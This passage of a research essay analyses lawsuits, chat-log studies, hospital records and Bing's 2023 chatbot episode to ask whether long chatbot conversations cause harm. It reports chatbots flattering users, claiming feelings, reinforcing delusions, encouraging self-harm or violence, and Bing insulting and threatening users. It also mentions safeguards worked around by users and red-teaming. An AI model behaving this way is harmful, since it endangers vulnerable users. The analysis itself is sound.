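However, earlier suicidal thoughts don't show that the chatbot made no difference, because a person who had been at risk for years might still have lived if the conversations had gone differently. Under California's standard jury instructions, jurors decide whether something was a "substantial factor" in causing harm, which need not be the only cause. A judge may also tell them that something was not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it. Much of the dispute therefore depends on what would have happened to Adam without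 ChatGPT, or with a version that had responded better.

The plaintiffs also reply that a company must foresee vulnerable users and design for them. In the petition to combine the cases, their lawyers argue that making a chatbot seem human is foreseeably harmful to such people. OpenAI can hardly argue that it didn't expect these users, because it wrote in its August statement that it sometimes encounters people in serious distress. It can still dispute how much protection it owed them.

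A user's earlier vulnerability may strengthen a case against OpenAI if the company knew about it. Michael Lines, a 34-year-old Californian with bipolar disorder, sued OpenAI on 1 July 2026. Reuters' *ChatGPT sued for 'fueling delusions'* (2026) describes his claim that GPT-4o turned a manic episode into a weeks-long delusion and that he then attempted suicide. Lines says he repeatedly told the chatbot that he took medication for his condition. His diagnosis is central to his case because he alleges that OpenAI knew of it and did nothing to protect him. Brooks's lawyers, by contrast, stress that he had no history of mental illness, which makes it easier to blame the product for his breakdown.

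The law can thus hold a company responsible for harm to people who were likely to have long conversations anyway. Self-selection may explain why Lines talked to ChatGPT for weeks during a manic episode, but it doesn't settle how ChatGPT should have replied. In a different set of cases, OpenAI has also argued that courts should not hold it to a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities about a patient's credible threats of violence (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*).

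### What the 100 referrals show

Heavy use raises the number of referrals to help, just as it raises the number of flagged messages. Even a total as large as a hundred is therefore less informative than how often ChatGPT gave a referral when it should have.

The Raines allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 messages for self-harm. If each of the about 100 referrals OpenAI cites answered a different flagged message, ChatGPT gave a referral in response to roughly a quarter of them. The share would be higher if some of the 377 messages were ChatGPT's own, and lower if some referrals answered messages that the software had missed. Not every flagged message needs a hotline number, especially if the previous reply contained one.

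A chatbot can refer a user to help many times and still give some very harmful replies. OpenAI's August statement describes the model giving a hotline number at first and an unsafe answer much later. According to the Raines, ChatGPT often suggested help and then continued the conversation.

MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) adds that, according to OpenAI, Adam told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted. OpenAI can use this to argue that others also had a chance to help. His statement also suggests that he didn't talk to ChatGPT simply because he had nobody else, although loneliness is a common explanation for such long use.

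The argument about the terms of use makes Adam look more like a persistent tester. The Raines' complaint does describe one occasion when ChatGPT at first gave him crisis resources instead of answering a question, then answered after he claimed a harmless purpose. But they allege that ChatGPT had suggested such a purpose shortly before.

A person in crisis may work around a refusal because the crisis makes the answer seem urgent. A researcher who sorts transcripts into either distressed users or people who bypass safeguards will misclassify this person, who belongs in both groups. Excluding conversations that show attempts to bypass safeguards, in order to remove testers, could also remove some of the people at greatest risk. A ban on using ChatGPT for self-harm does little to protect people at risk of it, because someone in crisis may ignore the ban.

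### Why the plaintiffs can't show how common harm is

People sue when something has gone badly wrong, so lawsuits leave out long conversations that ended well, such as a 300-message conversation that produced a working program. Choosing cases by their result is called selection on the outcome. Cases chosen this way can show how often harmed people had long conversations, but they can't be used to estimate how likely a long conversation is to cause harm.

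Suppose ten people in crisis come to serious harm after using a chatbot, and nine of them had at least one thread of more than 200 messages. The table shows two invented populations, each of 10,000 people in crisis, that could produce these ten cases.

| | Length has no effect | Length multiplies the risk by nine |
|---|---|---|
| People in crisis with a long thread | 9,000 | 5,000 |
| Harmed | 9 | 9 |
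| Risk | 1 in 1,000 | 1.8 in 1,000 |
| People in crisis without one | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Harmed | 1 | 1 |
| Risk | 1 in 1,000 | 0.2 in 1,000 |

If all ten people or their families sued, the lawsuits from both populations would look the same. To tell the populations apart, researchers would need to know how many people in crisis had long conversations and came to no harm, and the lawsuits don't include those people. Even a ninefold difference in risk could arise because people already at higher risk choose to have longer conversations.

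Suppose another 91,000 ordinary users, such as programmers and novelists, have long threads and none of them is harmed. In the first population, 9 in 10 of the harmed people would have had a long thread, but only 9 in 100,000 people with a long thread would have been harmed. Confusing these two figures would overstate the risk to people with long threads by a factor of 10,000.

Lawsuits may not represent everyone who was harmed, because only some cases lead to a suit. Cases involving long conversations may be more likely to do so, since a long transcript gives lawyers more evidence. For example, if 100 people were harmed, half of them after long conversations, and 18% of those cases led to lawsuits compared with 2% of the others, nine of the ten lawsuits would involve long conversations, even though only half of all the cases did.

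Families also have to find the transcripts. The Raines say ChatGPT's role would have stayed hidden if they had not searched Adam's devices. Lawyers then choose which cases to take, and the lawyers who filed the November suits said they were investigating dozens of other possible claimants. Researchers who collect chat logs from people reporting delusions face a similar selection problem.

Not all the lawsuits clearly involve heavy use. In October 2026, the parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, sued OpenAI over his suicide that April. In a press release by Tech Justice Law (2026), the new name of the organisation that represents Brooks, his father describes "a few conversations with ChatGPT over three months". LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) says his family reports no history of mental illness and only occasional use in the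 years before. If this account is right, a limit on daily hours would probably not have protected him. But one of the family's lawyers describes months of philosophical conversations, which would count as long use if measured in months rather than hours.

The suits are still useful evidence. A single authentic transcript is enough to show that a chatbot can support a delusion for weeks, and dated messages can show whether a person's fears began before or after the chatbot encouraged them. The cases could also produce some of the missing numbers, because courts can require companies to disclose internal records. The plaintiffs' lawyers expect terabytes of data. If those records show how many people used ChatGPT for ten hours a day in May 2025, and what happened to them, they would be far more informative about risk than many more complaints would be.

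### Rulings, settlements and new suits by December 2026

On 3 February 2026, a judge in San Francisco combined twelve cases against OpenAI, including those of the Raines and Brooks, and paused them until a court assigned a judge to manage them. OpenAI supported combining the cases, and the Raines opposed it. The judge made no finding about whether ChatGPT had harmed anyone.

A federal ruling in April, also procedural, concerned Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former tech worker who killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT reinforced his belief that she was spying on him. Their estates sued separately, and OpenAI wanted the federal court to dismiss his estate's suit. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that the judge let both suits continue, partly because ChatGPT might have contributed to the two deaths in different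 ways.

The suits against Character.AI are further along, but they have not produced a finding on whether the chatbot caused harm either. Megan Garcia sued the company in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. ABC 17 News reported that Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and four others in New York, Colorado and Texas, on terms that were not immediately available. A company may settle because it expects to lose or because it wants to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial, so the agreement is weak evidence about whether the chatbot caused Sewell's death.

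Before Garcia's case settled, the court decided that the chatbot counted as a product for her liability claims because those claims focused on specific design features. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) notes that OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service" in the combined cases. If the court accepts that description, the product liability claims could fail before a jury considers whether long conversations are dangerous.

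On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Florida had sued in June. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the October suits mainly allege that OpenAI made false claims of safety, especially to parents. The states also cite flattery and imitated emotion as evidence that OpenAI tried to make users dependent. Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026), in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, write that the alleged risks fall on children and "other vulnerable users". Whether OpenAI misled the public depends heavily on what it knew and told people, so the states may be able to win without showing how often long conversations cause harm.

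OpenAI retired GPT-4o, the model at the centre of the early suits, in February 2026. It had first taken the model offline in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, but brought it back for paying users after protests from people who described an emotional connection to it, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines* reported.

The months in between would be a poor time to compare GPT-4o with its successor. People had to pay for GPT-4o and choose it, so its remaining users probably included unusually many people who were attached to it. If GPT-4o had more emotional conversations, the reason could be its users as much as the model. A fall in emotional conversations after February would also be hard to interpret, because some of the most attached users may have moved to another company's chatbot.

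The allegations also continued after OpenAI retired GPT-4o. Habib's family says that on 30 March 2026, he asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life.

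## Nineteen people whose chat logs show delusions

For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore and colleagues obtained whole conversations from 19 people whose messages showed signs of delusions, which are false beliefs held firmly despite evidence against them. The logs include the ordinary messages that lawyers leave out of a legal complaint when they choose what the public sees.

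Some participants answered an online survey between September 2025 and January 2026. The researchers advertised it on social media, in public announcements and by word of mouth. Others came through the Human Line Project, a non-profit support group for people emotionally harmed by AI, and journalists referred some after investigating their stories. Allan Brooks, who is suing OpenAI, also helped the researchers find participants. The sample may therefore overlap with the plaintiffs, so counting it as independent confirmation of the lawsuits would be a mistake.

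The researchers excluded logs that weren't in English, were hard to process or showed no evidence of delusions, so all 19 logs contain delusions. Like the lawsuits, the study includes only cases selected for their outcome, so it can't show how often heavy chatbot use ends in delusion.

### Heavy users with mostly short conversations

The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The median conversation had 14 messages, or about seven turns, compared with three turns for ChatGPT users in ShareChat. The mean was about 82 messages, and the longest conversation had 5,067.

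The 19 people exchanged an average of about 20,600 messages each, but two of them accounted for 48% of all the messages. The heaviest user exchanged 121,415 messages in 583 days, or about 208 a day, counting both the user's and the chatbot's. Participants in the four-week ChatGPT trial averaged about 11 messages a day.

Five of the 19 show how loosely thread length and total use are related:

| Rank by total messages | Messages | Conversations | Median length | Longest thread |
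|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 121,415 | 984 | 31 | 1,418 |
| 4th | 28,622 | 551 | 8 | 1,424 |
| 5th | 25,657 | 527 | 6 | 1,542 |
| 7th | 17,952 | 624 | 8.5 | 706 |
| 15th | 1,302 | 1 | 1,302 | 1,302 |

A company that searched for threads of more than 1,000 messages would find ten of the 19 people. It would find the person with a single thread of 1,302 messages but miss the seventh-heaviest user, who exchanged nearly 18,000 messages, with no more than 706 in any thread.

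A cut-off of 100 messages, roughly equivalent to Anthropic's cut-off of 50 user messages, would include at least one conversation from each of the 19 people but discard more than half of their conversations. Half of the fifth-heaviest user's conversations had six messages or fewer, so a researcher who picked one at random could easily mistake it for an ordinary chat.

Most of the messages, however, are in the longer conversations. The shorter half of the conversations contains at most about 33,300 messages (2,380 × 14), less than 9% of the total. Selecting only long conversations could therefore capture most of what these people wrote but miss how often they came back and what they carried over from one conversation to the next.

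One participant asked the chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality, then pasted the message into many new conversations and kept revising it. A search for long threads would count each of these conversations separately, although the user saw them as one continuing relationship.

Clinicians also write in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* that a minority of users seem to drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis through many conversations over days or weeks. Disrupted sleep or withdrawal from other people may come first.

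The logs probably understate some people's use, because five participants supplied only one conversation each and may have had hundreds more.

### How the researchers coded the messages

Moore and colleagues read samples of the logs and developed 28 codes for things a user or chatbot might do in a message, such as a user expressing a delusion or a chatbot claiming that others admire the user. They then used a language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, to score how well each code fitted each message, from 0 to 10, given the three messages before it. They counted a code as present if the score was at least 7, or at least 9 for codes about harm and a few others.

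To check the model, they took 560 messages, 20 for each code, and had three people judge each one. The model agreed with the majority on 77.9% of them. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, so the researchers also calculated Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Given how often the model and the people each answered yes, they would have agreed on about 48.9% of messages by chance:

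(0.779 − 0.489) / (1 − 0.489) ≈ 0.57

The researchers report an agreement score of 0.566. The people who judged the messages agreed with each other only slightly more, scoring 0.613 on a similar measure, so part of the disagreement reflects how hard these messages are to judge.

Accuracy varied greatly between codes. The model flagged delusional thinking in 15.5% of user messages. In a check of 20 messages for that code, it flagged 12, and people agreed with eight of those. They also saw delusions in two of the eight it had not flagged. Twenty messages are too few to tell whether 15.5% is too high or too low.

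The chatbot presented itself as sentient in 21.2% of its messages. This figure is more reliable, because people agreed with the model's coding on 19 of the 20 messages checked. But the code covers any claim to have feelings, including "I love you", so the chatbot didn't necessarily declare itself conscious in a fifth of its replies.

Both percentages are averages of each person's own rate, which stops the two heaviest users from dominating them.

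### Delusions that grew out of ordinary use

Nine of the logs involved pseudoscientific theories, such as a way to travel faster than light, and nine involved the belief that the AI was sentient. Several started with ordinary tasks. One person writing a screenplay had the chatbot play a recurring character and fell in love with it. Another began by asking for career advice and ended up planning a wedding with one of the chatbot's characters.

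In *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in interviews with nine people who said they had been through such an episode. Participants often began with practical tasks and moved on to emotional support, role-play or intensive collaboration. Some lost sleep or money, or damaged their relationships.

Their accounts make it less likely that everyone in this group came to a chatbot looking for love or a cosmic discovery. But someone who starts by asking for help with work may already be lonely or unwell. Moore and colleagues say many of the same people took part in both studies, so the interviews don't independently support the logs.

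The results on suicidal and violent thoughts depend on very few people. The researchers checked by hand every message the model had flagged for either, and confirmed 69 suicidal and 82 violent ones. Only three participants sent five or more suicidal messages, and only two sent five or more violent ones. One participant died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

After suicidal messages, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of cases and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9%. After violent messages, it encouraged or assisted violence in 33.3% of cases, according to Moore and colleagues' summary of the published version, but the figure is 17% in one passage of the full paper.

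Even the 33.3% is uncertain, because the researchers hand-checked the users' violent messages but not all of the chatbot's replies. When people checked ten messages that the model had flagged as encouraging violence, they agreed with the model on only three. The model may be more accurate on replies to openly violent messages, but the researchers didn't test that separately.

### Romantic messages and longer conversations

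Fifteen of the 19 participants expressed romantic interest in the chatbot, in at least five messages each. (Elsewhere the full paper says all 19 did so, perhaps counting people with fewer such messages.) The link between such messages and longer conversations comes from an equation that Moore and colleagues fitted to individual messages for each code:

log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × (code present) + β₂ × (fraction of conversation completed) + error

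β₁ is the difference in the logarithm of remaining length between messages with and without the code, at the same relative position, so e raised to the power β₁ is the ratio of their remaining lengths. That ratio was above 2 for romantic interest and above 1.5 when the chatbot presented itself as sentient.

Romantic replies from the chatbot may keep the user talking, or a user who is already attached may stay longer and prompt those replies by flirting. Moore and colleagues support the first explanation by citing research in which companion apps responded to goodbyes with emotional manipulation.

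The regression can't tell these explanations apart, partly because of how it accounts for a message's position. In a conversation of N messages, the number remaining after a fraction f is

N × (1 − f)

If two messages are the same fraction of the way through their conversations, the one with twice as many messages after it must be in a conversation twice as long. Halfway through a 400-message conversation, for example, 200 messages remain, compared with 100 for a 200-message conversation. But the longer conversation also had twice as many messages before that point, so the result mainly shows that romantic messages occur in longer conversations. Comparing messages at the same absolute position, such as the 50th, would better test whether romance keeps people talking.

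Differences between people could also produce the result. Suppose one user flirts constantly and has 400-message conversations, while another never flirts and has 40-message conversations. The regression would link romance to conversations ten times as long, even if flirting didn't lengthen the first user's conversations. The researchers widened their margins of error because each person contributed many messages, but they didn't adjust for people's different habits, which they could do by comparing romantic and unromantic messages from the same person.

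The order of messages offers some evidence that users prompt the chatbot's expressions of love and claims of sentience. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to present itself as sentient. But the usual rate is calculated from all the logs, including those of people who hardly flirted. In a long romance, both sides will express love often, regardless of who started it.

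### No comparison with unharmed heavy users

In these logs, more than 70% of the chatbots' messages flattered or affirmed the user. This may have contributed to the delusions, but Moore and colleagues had no comparison group to test that. If the same model flattered programmers and novelists just as often, flattery alone could not explain why these 19 people developed delusions and others didn't.

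Researchers could apply the same codes to the logs of heavy ChatGPT users who have not reported harm, perhaps starting with the histories that Karnam and colleagues collected. Comparing people with similar total use would show which of the 28 codes are unusual in the delusional logs, but not which ones caused the delusions.

The results may also be specific to one model. Where the researchers could identify the model, 81% of the messages came from conversations with GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired, and about 12% from conversations with GPT-5. They found flattery and delusions with GPT-5 too, but had too little data to compare the two models.

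### How many people were already ill

Moore and colleagues had little information about the participants beyond the chats. Only four gave their age and sex. They were three men and one woman, all between 30 and 55. The researchers had no official diagnoses and relied on participants' own reports of harm, though journalists had corroborated some of the events.

The messages suggest many participants were vulnerable. Fifteen of the 19 mentioned having a mental disorder, diagnosed or suspected, in at least five messages, and 16 described feeling alone or cut off in at least five. But five messages is very few for someone who wrote thousands, and people agreed with the model on only six of the ten messages it flagged for mental disorders. The counts also don't show whether the problems began before the heavy use.

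Clinical records are more informative about earlier illness. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a study in which Danish researchers searched the notes of 53,974 psychiatric patients for mentions of chatbots. They found 38 patients whose chatbot use might have harmed their mental health, 11 of them through delusions. They also found 32 who appeared to use chatbots constructively, such as for company or to learn about their condition.

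All 38 were psychiatric patients because the researchers searched only psychiatric records. Some may not have been ill before they used a chatbot, since the search would also have included people who first saw a psychiatrist after a chatbot-related delusion. The true number of cases is probably higher, because clinicians didn't routinely ask about chatbots. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, one of the researchers, calls the cases the tip of the iceberg, but attributes part of their increase over time to greater awareness among staff.

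*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) recorded patients' earlier treatment. The researchers searched the records of 215,712 mental health patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee for mentions of AI and kept only patients with a psychotic disorder. Chatbot use had apparently worsened the psychosis in 28 patients (0.013% of the 215,712). The researchers compared these 28 with patients who used AI for ordinary purposes, and with patients who had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use.

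| | Chatbot worsened psychosis | Ordinary use | Delusions about AI only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 28 | 17 | 28 |
| Earlier psychiatric hospital stay | 57% | 82% | 79% |
| Earlier outpatient treatment | 86% | 94% | 79% |
| First psychotic episode | 61% | 18% | 29% |

Most of the 28 had received psychiatric care before, and most were having their first psychotic episode. At least 13 were in both groups (24 + 17 − 28), presumably because they had earlier been treated for something other than psychosis. The researchers judged that a chatbot had triggered new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three cases and had amplified existing symptoms in 18.

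Bergson and colleagues suggest that people in the early phase of psychosis are especially vulnerable to chatbots. That is plausible, but clinicians may ask more about recent habits when a patient first becomes psychotic than at later admissions. The early illness may also have led to the chatbot use, since a person with new suspicions has more reason to discuss them with a chatbot.

The researchers also had a category for chatbots that help develop a harmful story through repeated exchanges, which closely matches what happens in Moore and colleagues' logs, but they placed none of the 28 patients in it. This is weak evidence that such cases are rare, because the researchers worked from clinical notes, which are unlikely to record how a conversation developed over thousands of messages.

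*Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* found that suicidal thoughts and behaviour were the most common outcome among cases reported in the news, whereas delusions were the most common in the Danish notes. Journalists have good reason to cover deaths, so news coverage probably overstates how often suicide is the outcome.

Neither hospital study reports how long patients' conversations were, but case reports sometimes show when heavy use began. Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents found thousands of messages with a chatbot from the three months before she arrived at an emergency department with delusions. The chatbot's replies had suggested that she had supernatural powers. But she had also gone a week without sleep and had symptoms of an infection, so chatbot use was not the only possible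 cause.

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man whose episode was diagnosed as substance-induced, but the chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradicted medical advice.

*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes the clearest case of illness coming before heavy use. A 19-year-old man had already been diagnosed with psychosis and had taken medication for several weeks, with limited improvement, when he began spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. Those conversations can't have caused the onset of his psychosis, but they may have made it harder to treat.

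## Persistent testers: Bing's chatbot in February 2023 and public chat logs

Some people spend hours with a chatbot because they want to see what it will do, rather than because they believe or need what it writes. Journalists and technology enthusiasts did this in February 2023, when Microsoft gave a limited group early access to a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. Within days, some of them had published transcripts in which the chatbot insulted users, threatened them or said it loved them.

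### Two hours with Bing

The best-known transcript comes from Kevin Roose, a technology columnist who chatted with Bing for two hours on the evening of 14 February. In *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, Roose (2023) says he pushed it to test the limits of what it was allowed to say. He asked about its rules and then about its hidden desires, and it wrote that it wanted to be free of the rules. After about an hour, it wrote that its name was Sydney (Microsoft's code name for it during development) and that it loved him.

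Roose had not asked for a declaration of love, and he tried to change the subject. When he asked for help buying a garden rake, the chatbot gave ordinary advice with links, then went back to talking about love.

Axios' *Tech gurus call AI frightening, mind-blowing* (2023) reported that Ben Thompson, who writes a technology newsletter, also had a bizarre conversation with Bing's chatbot. The chatbot compared an Associated Press reporter to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, according to GBH's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some crazy and unhinged things* (2023). *Bing Unbound* describes a case in which it turned hostile without provocation, after someone asked when a film was showing.

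### Microsoft's explanation and the five-turn cap

In *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*, Microsoft attributed the chatbot's behavior to session length and to what users wrote. In sessions of 15 or more questions, the model could become confused about which question it was answering. It could also pick up the tone of the user's messages, but Microsoft said this took "a lot of prompting", so most people would never see it.

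On 17 February, Microsoft limited everyone to 5 turns per session and 50 per day. Its announcement, *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*, mentions only the first explanation, that very long sessions can confuse the model. It adds that the vast majority of people found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. If Microsoft counted both sides' messages, 50 messages would be about 25 turns, half of Anthropic's cut-off of 50 user messages.

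Days later, in *The new Bing and Edge – Increasing Limits on Chat Sessions*, Microsoft said it had introduced the cap because of "a handful of cases". It did not publish the total number of conversations, but at 1%, every 100,000 conversations would include 1,000 with at least 50 messages. Most very long sessions therefore probably ended without Microsoft learning of a problem, although some users may have received hostile replies and told nobody.

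### What the cap could and could not show

A cap applies to everyone, so it seems to offer a way round self-selection: if the hostile replies stopped, length would look like the cause. But a cap also gives testers fewer attempts. Suppose length has no effect, and each provocative message has an 8% chance of getting a hostile reply. The chance of at least one in a session is

- 30 turns: 1 − 0.92³⁰ ≈ 92%
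- 5 turns: 1 − 0.92⁵ ≈ 34%

The share of testers' sessions with a hostile reply would fall by almost two-thirds, even though the model was still just as likely to fail at each turn. A tester who used all 50 daily turns in ten short sessions would still receive four hostile replies a day on average. Microsoft would have needed to compare the share of replies that were hostile before and after the cap, but even that comparison would have been hard to interpret because the company was also changing the product daily.

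Roose's transcript suggests that both explanations were partly right. When Roose asked for help buying a rake after nearly two hours, the chatbot answered normally, so it could still handle an ordinary question in a long session. But it then went back to professing its love, which suggests that the earlier conversation was still influencing its replies. To separate the effects of length and provocation, Microsoft could have sent the same provocative message in a new session and at the end of a long, dull one. It could also have repeated Roose's test many times, asking an ordinary question after a long provocative session.

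Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that the length and range of the conversation might both have contributed to the chatbot's behavior, and that teasing a model down a "hallucinatory path" takes it further from reality.

### What happened to session limits

Users wanted longer chats back, and Microsoft raised the limits to 6 turns per session and 60 per day within a week. It also added a counter showing how many turns were left. The limits later reached 20 turns per session and 200 per day, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit*. About three months after the launch, Microsoft removed the waiting list and announced a move from single-use sessions to "multi-session" ones.

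Microsoft still defended a limit on session length in *The new Bing* (2023), an account of its safety work that it updated in April. It said that long sessions could produce replies that were repetitive, unhelpful or in the wrong tone, a problem it called "conversational drift".

Other products allowed much longer conversations. One person in the delusion logs had a single thread of 5,067 messages, and even a 200-turn cap would have ended it at about 400 messages. ChatGPT's memory also now carries details from one thread to the next, whereas Bing cleared the conversation after every session to avoid confusing the model.

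### How long conversations are in public logs

Microsoft did not publish its Bing conversations, but researchers have released several large collections from other services. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations with 25 models, collected on a free website where people could chat with one model or compare two. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gave free access to ChatGPT's models to anyone who agreed to let them publish the conversations. The newer *ShareChat* covers five services and contains conversations that people had made public through links.

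| Collection | How people took part | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Free website for trying and comparing models | 2.0 |
| WildChat, first release | Free access, no account | 2.5 |
| WildChat-4.8M, a later release | Free access, no account | 1.7 |
| ShareChat | Shared links | 4.6 |
| Karnam and colleagues' donors | Paid to donate their ChatGPT histories | 6.0 |

In the first WildChat release, about 59% of conversations had only one turn and 3.7% had more than ten. That is still about 38,000 conversations of more than ten turns. *ShareChat* (2025) gives a median of two turns for its own collection and one for both WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. (The higher WildChat figures in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* may come from a different selection of its conversations.)

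Because their donors were heavier users than most, Karnam and colleagues compared them with 300 WildChat users who met the same minimum number of conversations and active days. These users had nearly as many conversations each as the donors, 418 compared with 461, but averaged only 2.6 turns per conversation. People may use a free research website for quick requests and have their longer conversations elsewhere.

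*Early ChatGPT User Portrait through the Lens of Data* (2023) found threads of more than 700 messages in ShareGPT, another collection of shared chats, and excluded them from its length analysis as outliers. It suggests that these threads grew so long because people didn't start a new chat when they changed the subject.

### Who comes to a free and anonymous chatbot

WildChat was free and required no account, which affected who used it. Zhao and colleagues hosted it on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, so they expect many of its users to work in IT. People also posted links to it on Reddit, and anonymity may have attracted those who wanted to write things they wouldn't write under their own names. About a quarter of the data came from Russia and China, perhaps because people there had trouble getting ChatGPT.

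Some people may also avoid chatbots that record conversations for research, and someone in despair has good reason to. WildChat's users had to agree twice that their conversations could be published, and Karnam and colleagues warn that people behave differently when they know someone is recording them. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, automatic moderation flagged sexual content in 33,968 conversations and self-harm in 863. These logs are therefore a much better source on testers and writers of erotic fiction than on people in crisis.

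Some of the apparent heavy users may be programs. Hicke and Tomlinson found many WildChat prompts that followed identical templates for tasks such as translation, as if someone had connected a script to the free service. They also found that WildChat users resembled the most active users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot more than typical ones.

### Fiction writers in the long tail

In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) classified 573,453 English conversations from WildChat and found requests for fiction, including role-play, fan fiction and erotica, in 34% of them. When they counted only one conversation per user, the share fell to 7.1%.

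A few people account for most of the difference. Two per cent of the fiction users produced more than 80% of the fiction conversations. The researchers estimate that there were about 10,000 fiction users, so around 200 people started roughly 156,000 conversations, or about 770 each. The estimate relies on internet addresses, which several people may share and one person may change, but this can't explain such a high concentration.

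These users often request the same story again instead of continuing an old thread. One person revised a time-travel romance about a news editor in more than 30 conversations over several days. Gupta and colleagues call the most persistent users "infinite story demanders" and argue that many enjoy the endless variations, though some may be dissatisfied with the results.

Ordinary data cleaning can remove these users. To exclude shared networks, Hicke and Tomlinson dropped every address with more than 161 conversations, along with those that appeared in too many places or languages. This was sensible for their purpose, but it would also remove a single person who had 770 conversations from one address.

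Filters for offensive content remove both writers and testers. According to *Worth the Wait* (2026), the public release of WildChat-4.8M contains only conversations not flagged as toxic, and *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) excluded adversarial and explicit conversations before drawing its sample. In Gupta and colleagues' data, 71% of the English conversations labeled toxic were fiction.

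A toxicity filter also removes long conversations more often than short ones, because one flagged message is enough to exclude a whole thread. In the first WildChat release, 10.46% of user messages triggered at least one of two detectors. If flags were independent, a 20-turn conversation would have about an 89% chance of removal (1 − 0.8954²⁰), compared with about 10% for a single-turn conversation. Flags cluster in practice, so the real gap is smaller, but the clean release will still contain too few long conversations.

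### Curious, hostile and professional testers

People test chatbots for different reasons, which affect how long they stay. Roose was curious. He wasn't after a particular forbidden answer and kept going because the replies surprised him. A hostile tester wants to insult the chatbot or make it break its rules. A professional tester, often called a red-teamer, looks for failures so that a company can fix them.

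Public chat logs include many users who start conversations intending to provoke the chatbot. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, searched 777,453 English conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M for hostile messages. The share of conversations in which users harassed the chatbot ranged from 0.54% for one model to 7.21% for another. Most of this variation was already present in users' first messages, before the models had replied. Models with a reputation for few restrictions seem to attract people who want to test them.

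Attempts to pressure the chatbot were most common in the first message, at 1.14%, and half as common in the second. Many of these attempts were copied. In WildChat, Zhao and colleagues found one widely circulated text 3,903 times from 211 users, an average of about 18 times each. These users were persistent, but they may have been starting many short conversations rather than continuing long ones.

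Insults and threats, by contrast, rose from 0.53% of messages at the second turn to 1.25% at the twelfth in conversations that reached at least 12 turns. Because the same conversations contribute at both points, the rise can't be due to friendlier people leaving early. Zeng and colleagues attribute it to growing frustration, which would be an effect of conversation length on the user. However, their word-matching method is unreliable for this kind of hostility. An AI judge that checked a sample confirmed only 30% of the flagged insults and 11.5% of the flagged profanity, and some of the errors came from fiction and quoted text. If role-play becomes more dramatic as it goes on, some of the rise could come from characters insulting each other.

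### Why testing before release suits this group best

Persistent testers are the easiest long-conversation users for a company to imitate. Before the launch, Microsoft's specialists ran many rounds of red-teaming, trying to exploit the system as a hostile user would. They have the same aim as that user, can use the same circulating texts and don't need to be lonely, ill or in love. A company can also reuse what real testers write. Zheng and colleagues tested the safety of several models with 50 of their users' attempts to break the rules.

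The resemblance is weaker for long conversations. Zheng and colleagues also describe a dataset that Anthropic collected to train a model to be helpful and harmless, partly by paying people to seek out harmful replies. Its 143 contributors produced 338,704 conversations, about 2,370 each, with an average of 2.3 turns per conversation. So paid testers can be extremely heavy users without having long conversations. Microsoft conceded that long and intricate sessions were "not something we would typically find with internal testing", and Scott said that what Roose had found would be impossible to discover in a laboratory.

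A hired tester also usually knows what counts as a failure. A person with a list of dangerous topics to try may stop at the first refusal or forbidden answer, and might never keep talking for a second hour while the chatbot urges them to leave their spouse. Microsoft also employed testers who were not trying to break the system, but their work did not prevent the chatbot's unexpected behavior in February.

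Automated testing has the same gap. Microsoft had another AI system play the user, following templates its experts had written for conversations likely to turn harmful. GPT-4 then labeled the results. This method can cover far more conversations than human testers can, but only the kinds the experts thought to include.

Testers' conversations also show more about the model than about its effect on people. Roose slept badly after his conversation, but he knew that the declarations of love came from a program predicting text, and he had a column to write about them. Someone who believed them might have answered the same messages very differently. Transcripts from testers and people in crisis can still look alike, because people in crisis sometimes work around refusals too.

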